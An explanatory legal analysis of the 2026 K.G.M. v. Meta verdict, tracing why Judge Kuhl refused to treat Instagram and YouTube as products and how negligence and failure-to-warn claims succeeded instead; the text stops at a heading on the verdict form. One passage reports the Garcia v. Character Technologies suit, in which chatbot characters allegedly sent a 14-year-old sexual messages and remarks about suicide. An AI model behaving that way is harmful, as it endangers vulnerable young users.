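# Platform design as product defect or negligence in the Meta and YouTube addiction verdict

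## The case and the law behind it

*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms* is a California lawsuit over whether social media companies must pay for harm that the design of their platforms does to children. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google, which owns YouTube, liable and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman identified in court papers as K.G.M. Hers was the first American case about social media addiction to reach a jury, and about two thousand similar suits are pending.

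The jurors in K.G.M.'s case answered questions about negligence and failure to warn, and the court never asked them whether Instagram and YouTube are defective products. Neither the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) nor its *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026) contains the word "product" or "defect". News reports often get this wrong. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), which carried NPR's account, had the jurors weighing whether "the defective design of the platforms" caused K.G.M.'s distress. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who presided over the trial, had already ruled in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023) that the platforms are not "products" for purposes of product liability. K.G.M. therefore had to prove that the companies were careless, which a plaintiff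 suing over a defective product usually doesn't have to do.

### K.G.M. and the companies she sued

K.G.M. started on YouTube when she was 6. Reports differ on her age when she joined Instagram. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) gives 9, as does the AP story on her testimony published in Fortune (2026), while the NPR account gives 11. The difference matters little to the legal argument because both ages are below Instagram's own minimum of 13. She told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long".

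A family member sued on K.G.M.'s behalf in July 2023, when she was 17. The *Complaint* by the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Seattle firm that represents her, joined her claims with those of several other families, so the official case name begins with another plaintiff's initials, P.F., and mentions K.G.M. only in parentheses.

Her claims concerned how the platforms work. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists the features she blamed for her compulsive use: infinite scroll (a feed that never ends), autoplay (the next video starts by itself), constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations, and beauty filters that alter faces in photographs. She said that compulsive use had brought her anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's own appearance).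 At trial, she testified that her addiction made her mental health struggles worse. Meta argued that those struggles came from a turbulent home life. YouTube mainly argued that it is a video service, closer to television than to social media.

She originally also sued Snap, which runs Snapchat, and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. All four companies asked Judge Kuhl to end the case before trial, and she denied all four requests in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) of 5 November. Snap and TikTok then settled. Some later summaries date both settlements to December 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026), published at the time, dates Snap's to 20 January 2026 and TikTok's agreement in principle to 27 January, hours before jury selection began. Neither company disclosed its terms. Eric Goldman, a law professor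 at Santa Clara University, warned Bloomberg against reading much into the settlements: "We don't know if any money moved".

Meta and Google were the remaining defendants. The trial opened on 9 February, according to California Insider's *Young Plaintiff Testifies in Landmark Trial*, and the jurors heard evidence and argument for about a month. They then deliberated for more than 40 hours across nine days.

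### The award

Half of the $6 million is compensatory damages, which pay the plaintiff for the harm she suffered. The other half is punitive damages, which punish the defendants. The jury could add these only after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud.

The jury valued K.G.M.'s harm at $3 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% to YouTube ($0.9 million). After a second round of deliberation the same day, it added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $0.9 million against YouTube.

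| | Compensatory damages | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| YouTube (Google) | $0.9 million | $0.9 million | $1.8 million |
| Both companies | $3 million | $3 million | $6 million |

The totals match the Reuters figures in Claims Journal's *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). A figure of $3 million probably comes from a story published earlier on verdict day, before the jury had considered punitive damages, such as Huamani and Ortutay's *Meta and YouTube found liable in landmark child social media harm case* (2026).

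For companies of this size $6 million is a trivial sum. The case matters to them because of how many others resemble it.

### A test case and two proceedings

K.G.M.'s case was the first of three bellwethers that Judge Kuhl sent to trial. A bellwether is a test case tried early to show how juries may judge many similar claims. Its verdict does not bind the other plaintiffs, and a company that loses one may still win the next. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta, Google and others lawsuits re minors social media addiction* explains that such trials show both sides the weaknesses in their legal arguments and give them a figure to use in settlement talks, which can spare the court hundreds of near-identical trials.

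No one knows how large that bargain might be. Bloomberg counted about 2,500 personal injury cases in January 2026, and NPR counted about 2,000 related suits in March. Multiplying 2,500 by $6 million gives $15 billion, but that figure is very crude because some plaintiffs would lose and others, such as parents whose children died, might win far more. Before the trial, Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, put the companies' exposure in the billions and thought they "likely can't avoid paying hundreds of millions of dollars".

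The suits run in two parallel groups. Daily Journal's *Another judge says social media companies must face claims of targeting minors* gives their case numbers and starting dates.

The state proceeding, JCCP 5255, dates from 30 December 2022 and gathers the California cases, including K.G.M.'s, before Judge Kuhl in Los Angeles. To avoid arguing the same points hundreds of times, the plaintiffs filed one 300-page Master Complaint with 13 legal claims. Each plaintiff or family then filed a short form that adopts some or all of it and adds personal details. The companies first challenged the Master Complaint by demurrer, a California motion used to argue that a complaint fails in law even if every fact in it is true. Judge Kuhl tested the claims against three short forms, which did not include K.G.M.'s. Her 2023 ruling still shaped K.G.M.'s case, because when Meta raised Section 230 against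 K.G.M. in November 2025, Judge Kuhl referred the company to that ruling and found nothing new in its argument.

The federal proceeding, MDL 3047, began slightly earlier, on 6 October 2022. It groups the federal cases before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland and has a wider range of plaintiffs, including more than 1,000 school districts and about three dozen state attorneys general as well as injured users. The attorneys general sue under consumer protection law. The California Attorney General's *Ahead of Meta Trial, Attorney General Bonta Secures Critical Win* (2026) reported at the end of June that Meta had failed to stop their case before a trial then set for August.

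Neither judge can bind the other, and they disagreed early on the question of products. According to JURIST's *California federal judge rejects social media platforms' effort to dismiss lawsuit* (2023), Judge Gonzalez Rogers held in November 2023 that the companies owed their users a duty as makers of products. This split probably explains some of the loose use of "defective products" in coverage of the Los Angeles verdict, because the phrase has a legal basis in the Oakland litigation. The two groups of cases also share evidence. Judge Kuhl noted in her 2025 order that the federal court had supervised the plaintiffs' discovery from Meta. Discovery is the pre-trial process in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions.

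On 24 March 2026, one day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury in a third case ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. This case belongs to neither group, although newspapers tended to report them together. The state's attorney general had brought it under New Mexico's consumer protection law.

### Four bodies of law

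An injured person can win damages under strict product liability or negligence. Section 230 and the First Amendment are defenses, and either can defeat a claim that would otherwise succeed.

Strict product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes, even if the seller was careful. The defect may be in a single unit, such as a car that leaves the factory with a loose brake line, or in the design, such as a model whose brake line is too close to the exhaust in every car. The Master Complaint alleged a design defect, since infinite scroll is part of an app's design rather than an error in one child's copy. A seller can also be strictly liable for a missing warning. These rules apply only if the thing that caused the harm is a product.

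Negligence concerns the defendant's conduct. A plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken, and that this failure caused her harm. To prove causation, California law requires that the failure was a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means that it contributed more than remotely or trivially. It need not have been the only cause, or even the main one. A company can also be negligent if it fails to warn users of a danger that it knew or should have known about and that they would not notice. Negligence overlaps considerably with product liability, and the Master Complaint pleaded both design and failure to warn under each theory. The underlying facts are much the same for both, but only negligence requires the plaintiff to prove a lack of reasonable care.

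Section 230 is part of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996. Subsection (c)(1) forbids courts to treat an online service, or a person using one, as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else supplied. The statute calls the service an "interactive computer service" and whoever supplied the information an "information content provider". Instagram is an interactive computer service, and a teenager who posts a video there is an information content provider. Someone defamed by the video may sue the teenager but may not sue Instagram as if it were the publisher. The subsection does not mention design, features or addiction, so a court has to decide whether a complaint about autoplay treats YouTube as the publisher of the videos that play.

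The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. It can apply even when one private party sues another, because a court uses state power when it awards damages for speech. It also protects the expression involved in selecting and arranging other people's words, as a newspaper does with articles. Meta claimed the same protection for the way it organizes and presents users' posts. Congress could not remove this defense through ordinary legislation, as it could with Section 230.

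### Rulings from October 2023 to the appeal

Judge Kuhl made all of the rulings below except the federal one of November 2023.

- **13 October 2023.** She dismisses the strict product liability claims. Negligence goes forward against all the companies, and fraudulent concealment against Meta alone.
- **14 November 2023.** In the federal proceeding, Judge Gonzalez Rogers refuses to dismiss the whole case under Section 230 or the First Amendment.
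- **7 June 2024.** She rules on suits by school districts in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Opinion and Order re (1) Defendants' Demurrer to Certain School District Complaints* (2024).
- **19 July 2024.** The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct* (2024) settles which kinds of feature Section 230 removes as a basis for liability.
- **8 January 2025.** Ruling on amended short-form complaints, she rejects the argument that endless scroll resembles a publisher's choice of what to print.
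- **22 September 2025.** She allows 10 of 11 experts for the plaintiffs to testify that social media can cause the harms at issue, as Law.com reported in *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025).
- **5 November 2025.** She denies summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no factual dispute needs a jury, to all four companies in K.G.M.'s case. Three cases go forward to bellwether trials, according to Atkins (2025), in *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*.
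- **25 March 2026.** The jury finds Meta and YouTube liable for negligence and failure to warn.
- **9 June 2026.** She denies both companies a new trial, as Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reported. She also refuses to set the verdict aside and leaves the full award in place, according to the plaintiff's lawyers in the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026).
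- **7 and 13 July 2026.** Meta files its notice of appeal on the first date, reported by So (2026), in *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*. YouTube follows on the second, reported in ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

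## Why the court refused to treat Instagram and YouTube as products

In May 2023 the plaintiffs in the state proceeding filed a Master Complaint that described Instagram, Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat as defective products. They claimed that the companies had built all five apps to make young people use them compulsively. One technique they blamed was the intermittent variable reward, in which an app delivers likes, hearts and other signs of approval at unpredictable times. They said this forms a stronger habit than rewards that arrive on schedule.

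Judge Kuhl's October ruling in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) summarized the pleading, which the plaintiffs had clearly written with product liability law in mind. To show that the apps were products, they alleged that the companies mass-marketed them and gave every user the same software. To show that the products were defective, they alleged that neither children nor parents expect an app to be addictive when a child uses it as the company intended. They also listed 22 changes they considered feasible and affordable, including reliable age checks, better parental controls, limits on session length, and a feed with a beginning and an end.

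Four of the 13 claims, two for strict liability and two for negligence by a product's maker, required the apps to be products. The strict liability claim over design would have helped the plaintiffs most, because jurors would have judged the apps themselves without considering what Meta or Google knew or intended.

In California, whether something is a product is a question of law, so the judge decides it, not the jury. Judge Kuhl decided it on a demurrer, so the product claims would have failed even if the plaintiffs could prove everything they alleged about the apps.

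### Two tests for a defective design

The California Supreme Court held in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) that a plaintiff may prove a design defect in either of two ways.

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The notes to the standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, justify the test on the ground that people who ordinarily use certain products understand what those products do and how they can cause harm. Jurors may infer a defect from that knowledge, and when they can, the manufacturer may not defend the design with expert evidence that it does more good than harm.

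Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its risks. Jurors consider, among other things, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and what disadvantages it would have had. The test also shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. Once the plaintiff has proved four basic facts, jurors must decide for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the benefits outweigh the risks, according to the wording quoted in *The New CACI Jury Instructions*, a commentary by the law firm Bowman and Brooke.

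No jury applied these tests to autoplay, but if K.G.M. had been able to claim that it was a design defect in YouTube, she would have argued under the consumer expectations test that no parent who hands a six-year-old a tablet expects a video player to cause an addiction. YouTube would have answered that users expect the next video to start, and it does. The jurors might have struggled to choose, because most people know that a kitchen blender shouldn't explode but not how much autoplay a six-year-old can safely watch.

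Under the risk-benefit test, K.G.M. would first have had to prove that autoplay was a substantial factor in her harm. YouTube would then have had to prove that the feature's benefits outweighed its risks. YouTube could have cited hands-free viewing and uninterrupted music, while K.G.M. could have cited longer sessions, lost sleep and compulsive use by children. She could also have proposed a player that stops after each video on a child's account until the child presses play. Such a player would probably cost little to build, so the dispute would have been mostly about how much convenience viewers would lose. If the jurors had found the risks and benefits evenly balanced, K.G.M. would have won, because YouTube carried the burden of proof. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff carries that burden and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

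### Judge Kuhl's reasons

Judge Kuhl started with the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The *Restatement* defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can count if people distribute and use them in a sufficiently similar way, but services never do. Judge Kuhl wrote that platforms are not tangible because "one cannot reach out and touch them", so the plaintiffs could succeed only by analogy to tangible property.

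She judged the analogy by the problems that product liability was meant to solve. Before courts created it, injured consumers faced two obstacles. A rule called privity often let them sue only the seller, usually a shop. If they did reach the manufacturer, they had to find the careless act inside its factory. Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued for strict liability in a separate opinion in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), and the court adopted it in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963). The reasoning was that manufacturers can prevent and insure against such injuries better than consumers can.

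The social media plaintiffs dealt with the companies directly, so privity was not an obstacle. They alleged that the companies had chosen these features deliberately, which in Judge Kuhl's words were not "bugs", and knew or should have known that children would suffer. They therefore did not need a rule that makes a blameless manufacturer pay for a defect it never anticipated.

The comparison with services also counted against the plaintiffs. A service provider usually deals directly with customers and adapts the work to their needs. The plaintiffs had stressed that everyone receives the same software. Judge Kuhl accepted this but noted their other allegation, that the algorithms analyze each user and tailor the experience to keep that user watching. Two children who open Instagram may see entirely different feeds, unlike two buyers of the same car model, who get the same brakes. She wrote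 that the platforms resemble services in these respects, but she did not hold that they are services.

The parties also argued over cases about information. The best known is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two mushroom enthusiasts became severely ill after relying on a reference book to identify wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher under strict liability. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against them. It reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product but its ideas and expression are not, so a reader harmed by following its advice has no product claim.

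A California court had treated an aviation chart as a product in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1985). The chart omitted the highest land near an airport, and the court allowed a strict liability claim after a crash. The social media plaintiffs cited the decision to show that a product need not be tangible. The precedent was awkward for them because the chart was defective only in the information it gave, and a claim that information on Instagram was wrong would have invited a defense under Section 230. Judge Kuhl added that every pilot using the chart would encounter the same error, whereas a personalized feed varies from user to user.

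She found no case holding that software in general is a product. The most helpful to the plaintiffs was *Hardin v. PDX* (2014), in which a patient went blind after a pharmacy program shortened drug warnings and left out the most serious one. The appeals court let the product claim continue, but mainly because the software company had not properly argued the point. The plaintiffs also cited *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a suit by parents who blamed their sons' deaths on a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit called Snapchat a product in passing, but nobody had asked it to decide whether product law applied.

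Electricity was a better analogy because it is intangible, yet the law treats it as a product. In *Pierce v. Pacific Gas & Electric* (1985), a woman received a severe shock when 7,000 volts surged into her home. The court applied strict liability to the utility because doing so would make claims easier to prove, improve public safety and spread the cost of injuries among customers. Judge Kuhl acknowledged that some of these reasons arguably supported the social media plaintiffs too. But she wrote that if these reasons were enough on their own, virtually every injury claim would become a product claim.

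Judge Kuhl's last objection was that both design-defect tests assume a fixed thing with a known purpose, such as a lawn mower, which should cut grass without injuring anyone. People use a platform for different purposes. A grandmother may want to see family photographs, a business may want to find customers, and a teenager may want comments on her pictures. Judge Kuhl therefore saw no single set of expectations or benefits for jurors to apply. This is a good argument about a platform as a whole but a weaker one about a single feature, since autoplay starts another video whatever brought the viewer to YouTube.

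Judge Kuhl concluded that jurors should examine the companies' conduct rather than treat Instagram and YouTube as products. She wrote that applying product liability would be like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole". She dismissed all four product claims, including two for negligence that the plaintiffs had also based on product law. A separate claim for ordinary negligence survived and became the basis of K.G.M.'s trial.

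### The federal ruling on individual features

A month later, on 14 November 2023, Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California considered much the same allegations in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*. The federal plaintiffs had chosen New York and Georgia law for the product claims at this stage, so she did not contradict Judge Kuhl on California law. Neither New York nor Georgia had a settled definition of a product, so she turned to the same Restatement.

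The two judges reached different results but agreed on some points. The federal plaintiffs argued that the apps were tangible because they buzz and make noises, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers replied that the phones do this. She was also not persuaded by a comparison between downloading an app and buying a storage container. The plaintiffs cited contract cases from the 1980s in which courts had treated software as "goods", but she found those programs too different from modern platforms. The companies themselves call their platforms "products". Both judges concluded that this does not settle the legal question, though Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed that a label can be one factor.

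The judges differed over what to classify. Judge Gonzalez Rogers criticized both sides for an "all or nothing" approach and examined the alleged defects separately. She considered whether each feature was more like something tangible in how people use and distribute it, or more like ideas and expression. All nine alleged defects that reached this stage passed the test.

| Alleged defect | Why it could proceed as a product claim |
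|---|---|
| Weak age checks, parental controls and notifications to parents (three defects) | They resemble parental locks on medicine bottles and televisions, and concern access to the app rather than its content |
| No optional or default limits on time in the app (two defects) | Such limits resemble timers, alarms and the screen-time settings on phones |
| Obstacles to deleting an account | Deletion has nothing to do with ideas, and users do it without help from staff, which distinguishes it from a service |
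| No labels on edited images | The labeling tool is separate from the image, though the judge called this "a closer question" |
| Filters that alter a face or display the user's speed | The companies had themselves called filters "tools", and *Lemmon* supported the claim about speed |
| No way to report child sexual abuse material without logging in | The requirement to log in is a matter of interface and system design |

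The table omits infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendation algorithms. Section 230 and the First Amendment had already barred claims over many of the alleged defects, and Judge Gonzalez Rogers analyzed only the rest as possible products. Of the five features that K.G.M. blamed for her compulsive use, only beauty filters were on the federal list. The ruling therefore gives little direct support to the claim that an endless feed is a defective product.

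The ruling was also preliminary. Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided that the plaintiffs had plausibly described products, but they still had to prove that the features were defective and had caused harm. The precedent she found most similar was *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida court treated the ride-hailing company's app as a product. The plaintiff blamed a crash on a design that trained drivers to keep checking their phones. She described the court as an intermediate appellate court, but her citation is to a circuit court, which is primarily a trial court. Its decision therefore carries less weight than her description implies.

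### Later rulings on apps and chatbots

Under the federal approach, a plaintiff who names a feature can still lose. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (2025), the plaintiffs objected to the tools for reporting harmful videos. The court drew on Judge Gonzalez Rogers's ruling, according to the law firm Dechert, but still dismissed the product claims. Another firm, Benesch, quotes the decision to explain that the plaintiffs were really objecting to what the companies did after receiving the reports. The reporting tool worked, but the companies left up videos the plaintiffs wanted removed.

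Chatbots raise the same question, except that the company's own software produces the words. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with artificial characters on the Character.AI app. She complained about what the characters wrote, including sexual messages and remarks about suicide, and about how the company had designed the app. The company argued that its app was a service. On 21 May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the product claims. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes the court as saying that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects".

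The holding in *Garcia* is narrower than that article's title suggests. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that the app counts as a product only where the defect lies in its design, not in ideas or expressions within it. Product status still had practical consequences, as the court also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because its technology had allegedly gone into the app. Like the federal social media ruling, *Garcia* came before any trial and concerned another state's law. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautioned that such early victories may give plaintiffs false hope about how these cases will end.

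### The case for extending product law, and the case against

Morgan Mitruka, a research fellow at the California Constitution Center, argues in SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* (2026) that product liability should extend to platforms. Mitruka's main objection is that Judge Kuhl confused a platform with its output. Users see different posts, but the company distributes the same code for scrolling, notifications and recommendations to everyone. A hammer is the same product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. A platform also differs from a doctor or lawyer, who exercises personal judgment for each client.

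The argument works best for individual features. Mitruka writes that the state plaintiffs had defined their products as individual features, but Judge Kuhl understood them to mean the applications as a whole. A complaint about autoplay alone might have avoided her objection that people use platforms for too many purposes. A claim about recommendations would be harder to save, because the plaintiffs object to the personalization itself.

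Mitruka also denies that platforms have any direct relationship with their billions of users. That is hard to accept, since an Instagram user opens an account with Meta, while the customer in Traynor's time had no dealings with the factory. But another of Traynor's concerns, that consumers could no longer judge the soundness of what they bought, fits social media fairly well. Unlike the company that wrote it, a parent can't inspect a recommendation algorithm.

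California courts have extended product law before. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), an appeals court applied strict liability to Amazon over goods that other businesses sold through its website. In *Neville v. Snap* (2024), families sued after children died from fentanyl they had bought from other Snapchat users. Another judge of the Los Angeles court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and declined to dismiss the product claims on a demurrer. Other courts have rejected such claims against Facebook and Snapchat, often with little explanation. Trial courts have also divided over Uber's app, and Mitruka considers the question still open in California.

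The argument against extending strict liability to platforms relies heavily on *Winter*. Strict liability would hold a publisher responsible for a harmful idea no matter how careful it had been, and a platform exists mainly to deliver other people's ideas. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had applied *Winter* in 2022, when she dismissed a claim that Netflix's recommendations had pushed a series involving suicide to a girl who later killed herself. She reasoned that there would have been no claim without the series. She distinguished the social media cases because the plaintiffs blamed the design of the platforms rather than one identifiable show. That distinction is easy to see for age checks and account deletion but much less clear for a feed, because scrolling through a feed with no content would harm nobody.

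Mitruka's weakest claim is that without strict liability the companies would have no incentive to make their platforms less addictive. Negligence liability also creates an incentive, and K.G.M. won $6 million without a product claim. Strict liability would make it easier for plaintiffs to win, because Meta and YouTube would have to justify their designs under the risk-benefit test, whereas a plaintiff in a negligence case must prove that they were careless.

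## How negligence replaced product defect, and what the jury found

After Judge Kuhl dismissed the product claims in October 2023, the plaintiffs in the state proceeding still had a claim for ordinary negligence, based on largely the same facts. They objected to endless feeds, unpredictable rewards and age checks that a child can pass by typing a false birthday. They also alleged that the companies let children open several private accounts and hide their activity from their parents. Instead of arguing that Instagram was a defective product, the plaintiffs now had to show that Meta was careless in designing and running it.

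Negligence has four elements: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and damage of a kind the law compensates. None of these depends on what the defendant makes or sells, so people can sue drivers, surgeons and landlords for negligence. Suppose a company learns from its own research that late-night notifications keep 12-year-olds awake, and that it could cheaply turn off those notifications on children's accounts. If it leaves them on, a jury may find a breach, whether a notification is a product, a service or neither.

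The law firm Armstrong Teasdale (2026) calls this a "centuries-old, bedrock legal principle" and thinks jurors could apply it without a doctorate in engineering or dozens of technical experts. That is fair about breach, but causation was more technical, and Judge Kuhl let ten of the plaintiffs' experts testify about it.

### The duty to young users

The judge decides whether a duty exists. Judge Kuhl started from section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a "want of ordinary care or skill". Because this is the default rule, the plaintiffs did not need an earlier case about social media, and the companies had to justify an exemption. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had tied the duty to the companies' status as product makers, as JURIST reported, but the duty Judge Kuhl recognized does not depend on whether an app is a product.

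Judge Kuhl relied on *Hacala v. Bird Rides* (2023), in which a pedestrian tripped just after twilight over an electric scooter that Bird rented out through an app. The appeals court held that Bird owed her a duty of care because it could track its scooters, failed to remove badly parked ones and knew that pedestrians would not see them at night without proper lights. The duty came from the way Bird managed its property, and Judge Kuhl reasoned that the social media companies must likewise take care in managing their platforms. The plaintiffs in her case used those platforms, so they had a closer relationship with the companies than the pedestrian, a passer-by, had with Bird.

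The companies objected that they had no "special relationship" with their users, such as a school has with its pupils. Judge Kuhl did not need to decide the point because the plaintiffs alleged that the companies had created the danger themselves. Such a relationship matters when plaintiffs seek protection from a danger someone else created, because the law rarely requires anyone to rescue a stranger.

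She then considered whether public policy called for an exemption, using seven factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). Three concern the link between the conduct and the harm: how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely it is connected to the defendant's conduct. The other four concern moral blame, preventing future harm, the burden of liability and the availability of insurance.

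Foreseeability is the most important factor. A judge has to decide whether this kind of carelessness is likely enough to cause this kind of harm, not whether Meta could have predicted the harm to one particular girl. The plaintiffs alleged that the companies wanted heavy use and had learned from their own research and from independent medical studies that it could damage minors' health. The harm was also certain enough, since the plaintiffs described eating disorders, lost sleep and attempted suicide. The companies argued that these injuries were "several steps removed" from their features, but Judge Kuhl left that dispute to the jury.

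Foreseeable harm does not always create a duty. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks*, decided earlier in 2023, the California Supreme Court accepted that an employer could foresee its workers carrying COVID-19 home to their families, but refused to impose a duty because the burden on employers and society would be too great. The social media plaintiffs therefore also needed the policy factors to favor a duty.

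Control mattered most among these factors. Judge Kuhl contrasted unsophisticated minors with companies that "exercised total control over how their platforms functioned". The plaintiffs alleged that the companies could have redesigned their feeds but chose not to. The companies did not argue about moral blame or preventing future harm, so she decided both without opposition. They also did not claim that insurance would be hard to obtain. That omission looks more damaging now. The Spokesman-Review's *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit* reported that shortly before the verdict, a Delaware court cleared Meta's insurers of responsibility for several thousand such lawsuits.

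The companies objected mainly to the burden of a duty to prevent addiction, which they warned would have no natural limit. They cited a case in which a casino was not held liable to a gambler who had asked to be kept out. Judge Kuhl replied that nobody in that case had accused the casino of manipulating the gambler, who was also an adult. Her limit on the duty thus depends on the users' youth and the companies' alleged manipulation of them. At the time of the verdict, Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at Berkeley, told The Spokesman-Review that the case should never have reached a jury, because "all media tries to keep people on" and coming back.

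### Why school districts could not sue for negligence

Judge Kuhl set a firmer limit on 7 June 2024, when she ruled on complaints by four public school districts in California, Florida, Rhode Island and Washington. The districts said students' compulsive use of social media had forced them to spend money on mental health services, discipline, new teaching plans and sleeves that block phone signals. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, summarized the main grievance as the drain on counseling and other resources. Three of the districts sued for negligence, and all four sued for public nuisance, a claim over interference with the health or safety of a community.

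The Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed all four complaints. The negligence claims failed mainly because of the economic loss rule, under which a careless defendant usually owes nothing to people who lose money without suffering personal injury or property damage. Judge Kuhl relied on *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), brought by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove nearby residents from their homes. The California Supreme Court denied the businesses recovery because it saw no sensible way to limit liability.

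Judge Kuhl saw the same difficulty with schools. If public schools could recover, private schools and colleges could too. Employers could claim for working days lost to depression that began in adolescence, and health services could claim for treatment. She quoted Benjamin Cardozo's warning, from a 1931 New York case, against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

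One district, in Brevard County, Florida, alleged physical damage. Somebody had ripped a bathroom sink from the wall, and footprints indicated that a student had jumped on it. Judge Kuhl held that such claims were either too remote from the companies' conduct or barred by Section 230.

The ruling helps define the duty that K.G.M. relied on. The districts still lost even though they had alleged that the companies both foresaw and wanted use during the school day. K.G.M. could sue because she claimed that platforms she used herself had injured her own health. Judge Kuhl had praised the common law's ability to adapt when she let the children's negligence claims proceed, but she refused to extend it for the districts. The two positions are compatible because negligence law ordinarily compensates the person directly injured.

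Judge Gonzalez Rogers disagreed with Judge Kuhl about schools, so districts can pursue in Oakland a kind of claim that Kuhl dismissed in Los Angeles. Levin Papantonio, a law firm for plaintiffs in the federal proceeding, reports that Gonzalez Rogers rejected the economic loss argument and allowed districts to claim the cost of managing students' compulsive use. She cut their claims over property damage, crime and threats.

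### Failure to warn without a product

Unlike a design claim, which is about what a company built, a warning claim is about what the company told people. Under a duty to warn, YouTube could keep autoplay as it is if it clearly told parents what the feature might do to a child.

The failure-to-warn claim nearly disappeared with the product claims. The plaintiffs had pleaded it as part of product law, so Judge Kuhl dismissed it in October 2023 without deciding whether it could exist separately. They tried again in seven short-form complaints, three of them from the same lawsuit as K.G.M.'s, under the heading "Non Product Negligent Failure to Warn", but included no facts under that heading. In March 2024 the Los Angeles County Superior Court rejected the claim as inadequately pleaded but let them amend it. Judge Kuhl said she needed to know which danger they meant, because Section 230 might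 bar the claim if the danger was other users' posts.

The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and the companies argued that the law recognized no failure-to-warn claim outside product liability. At a hearing in October 2024, Judge Kuhl answered that the rules on warnings are not strictly limited to products, as Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Addiction Bid Gets Skeptical Judge Hearing* (2024) reported. She allowed the claim in January 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Company Novel Design Claims Can Proceed in L.A.* (2025), she reasoned that under California law, anyone who creates a danger must warn the people it could injure. That rule covers dangers of any kind, so the claim does not depend on whether the apps are products. Scharf's *Social Media Apps Fail To Trim Calif. Mental Health Mass Tort* (2025) adds that the claim could proceed where the danger came from an app's own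 features.

Meta and Google attacked the claim again in K.G.M.'s own case, arguing that a warning would have made no difference. Meta pointed out that she had not even read Instagram's terms of service. Judge Kuhl answered in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2025), the November order that denied summary judgment, that K.G.M.'s expert on warnings wanted them "large" and "prominently placed", not added as another paragraph in the terms of service. Nobody disputed that K.G.M. and her mother had never seen a warning about Instagram's safety.

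K.G.M.'s mother learned of the dangers from *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter began using the apps. She testified that had she known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone". This was evidence that a warning could have changed what happened, which was enough to send the claim to a jury, although she was speaking in hindsight and many parents who have heard such warnings still buy their children phones.

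### The verdict form

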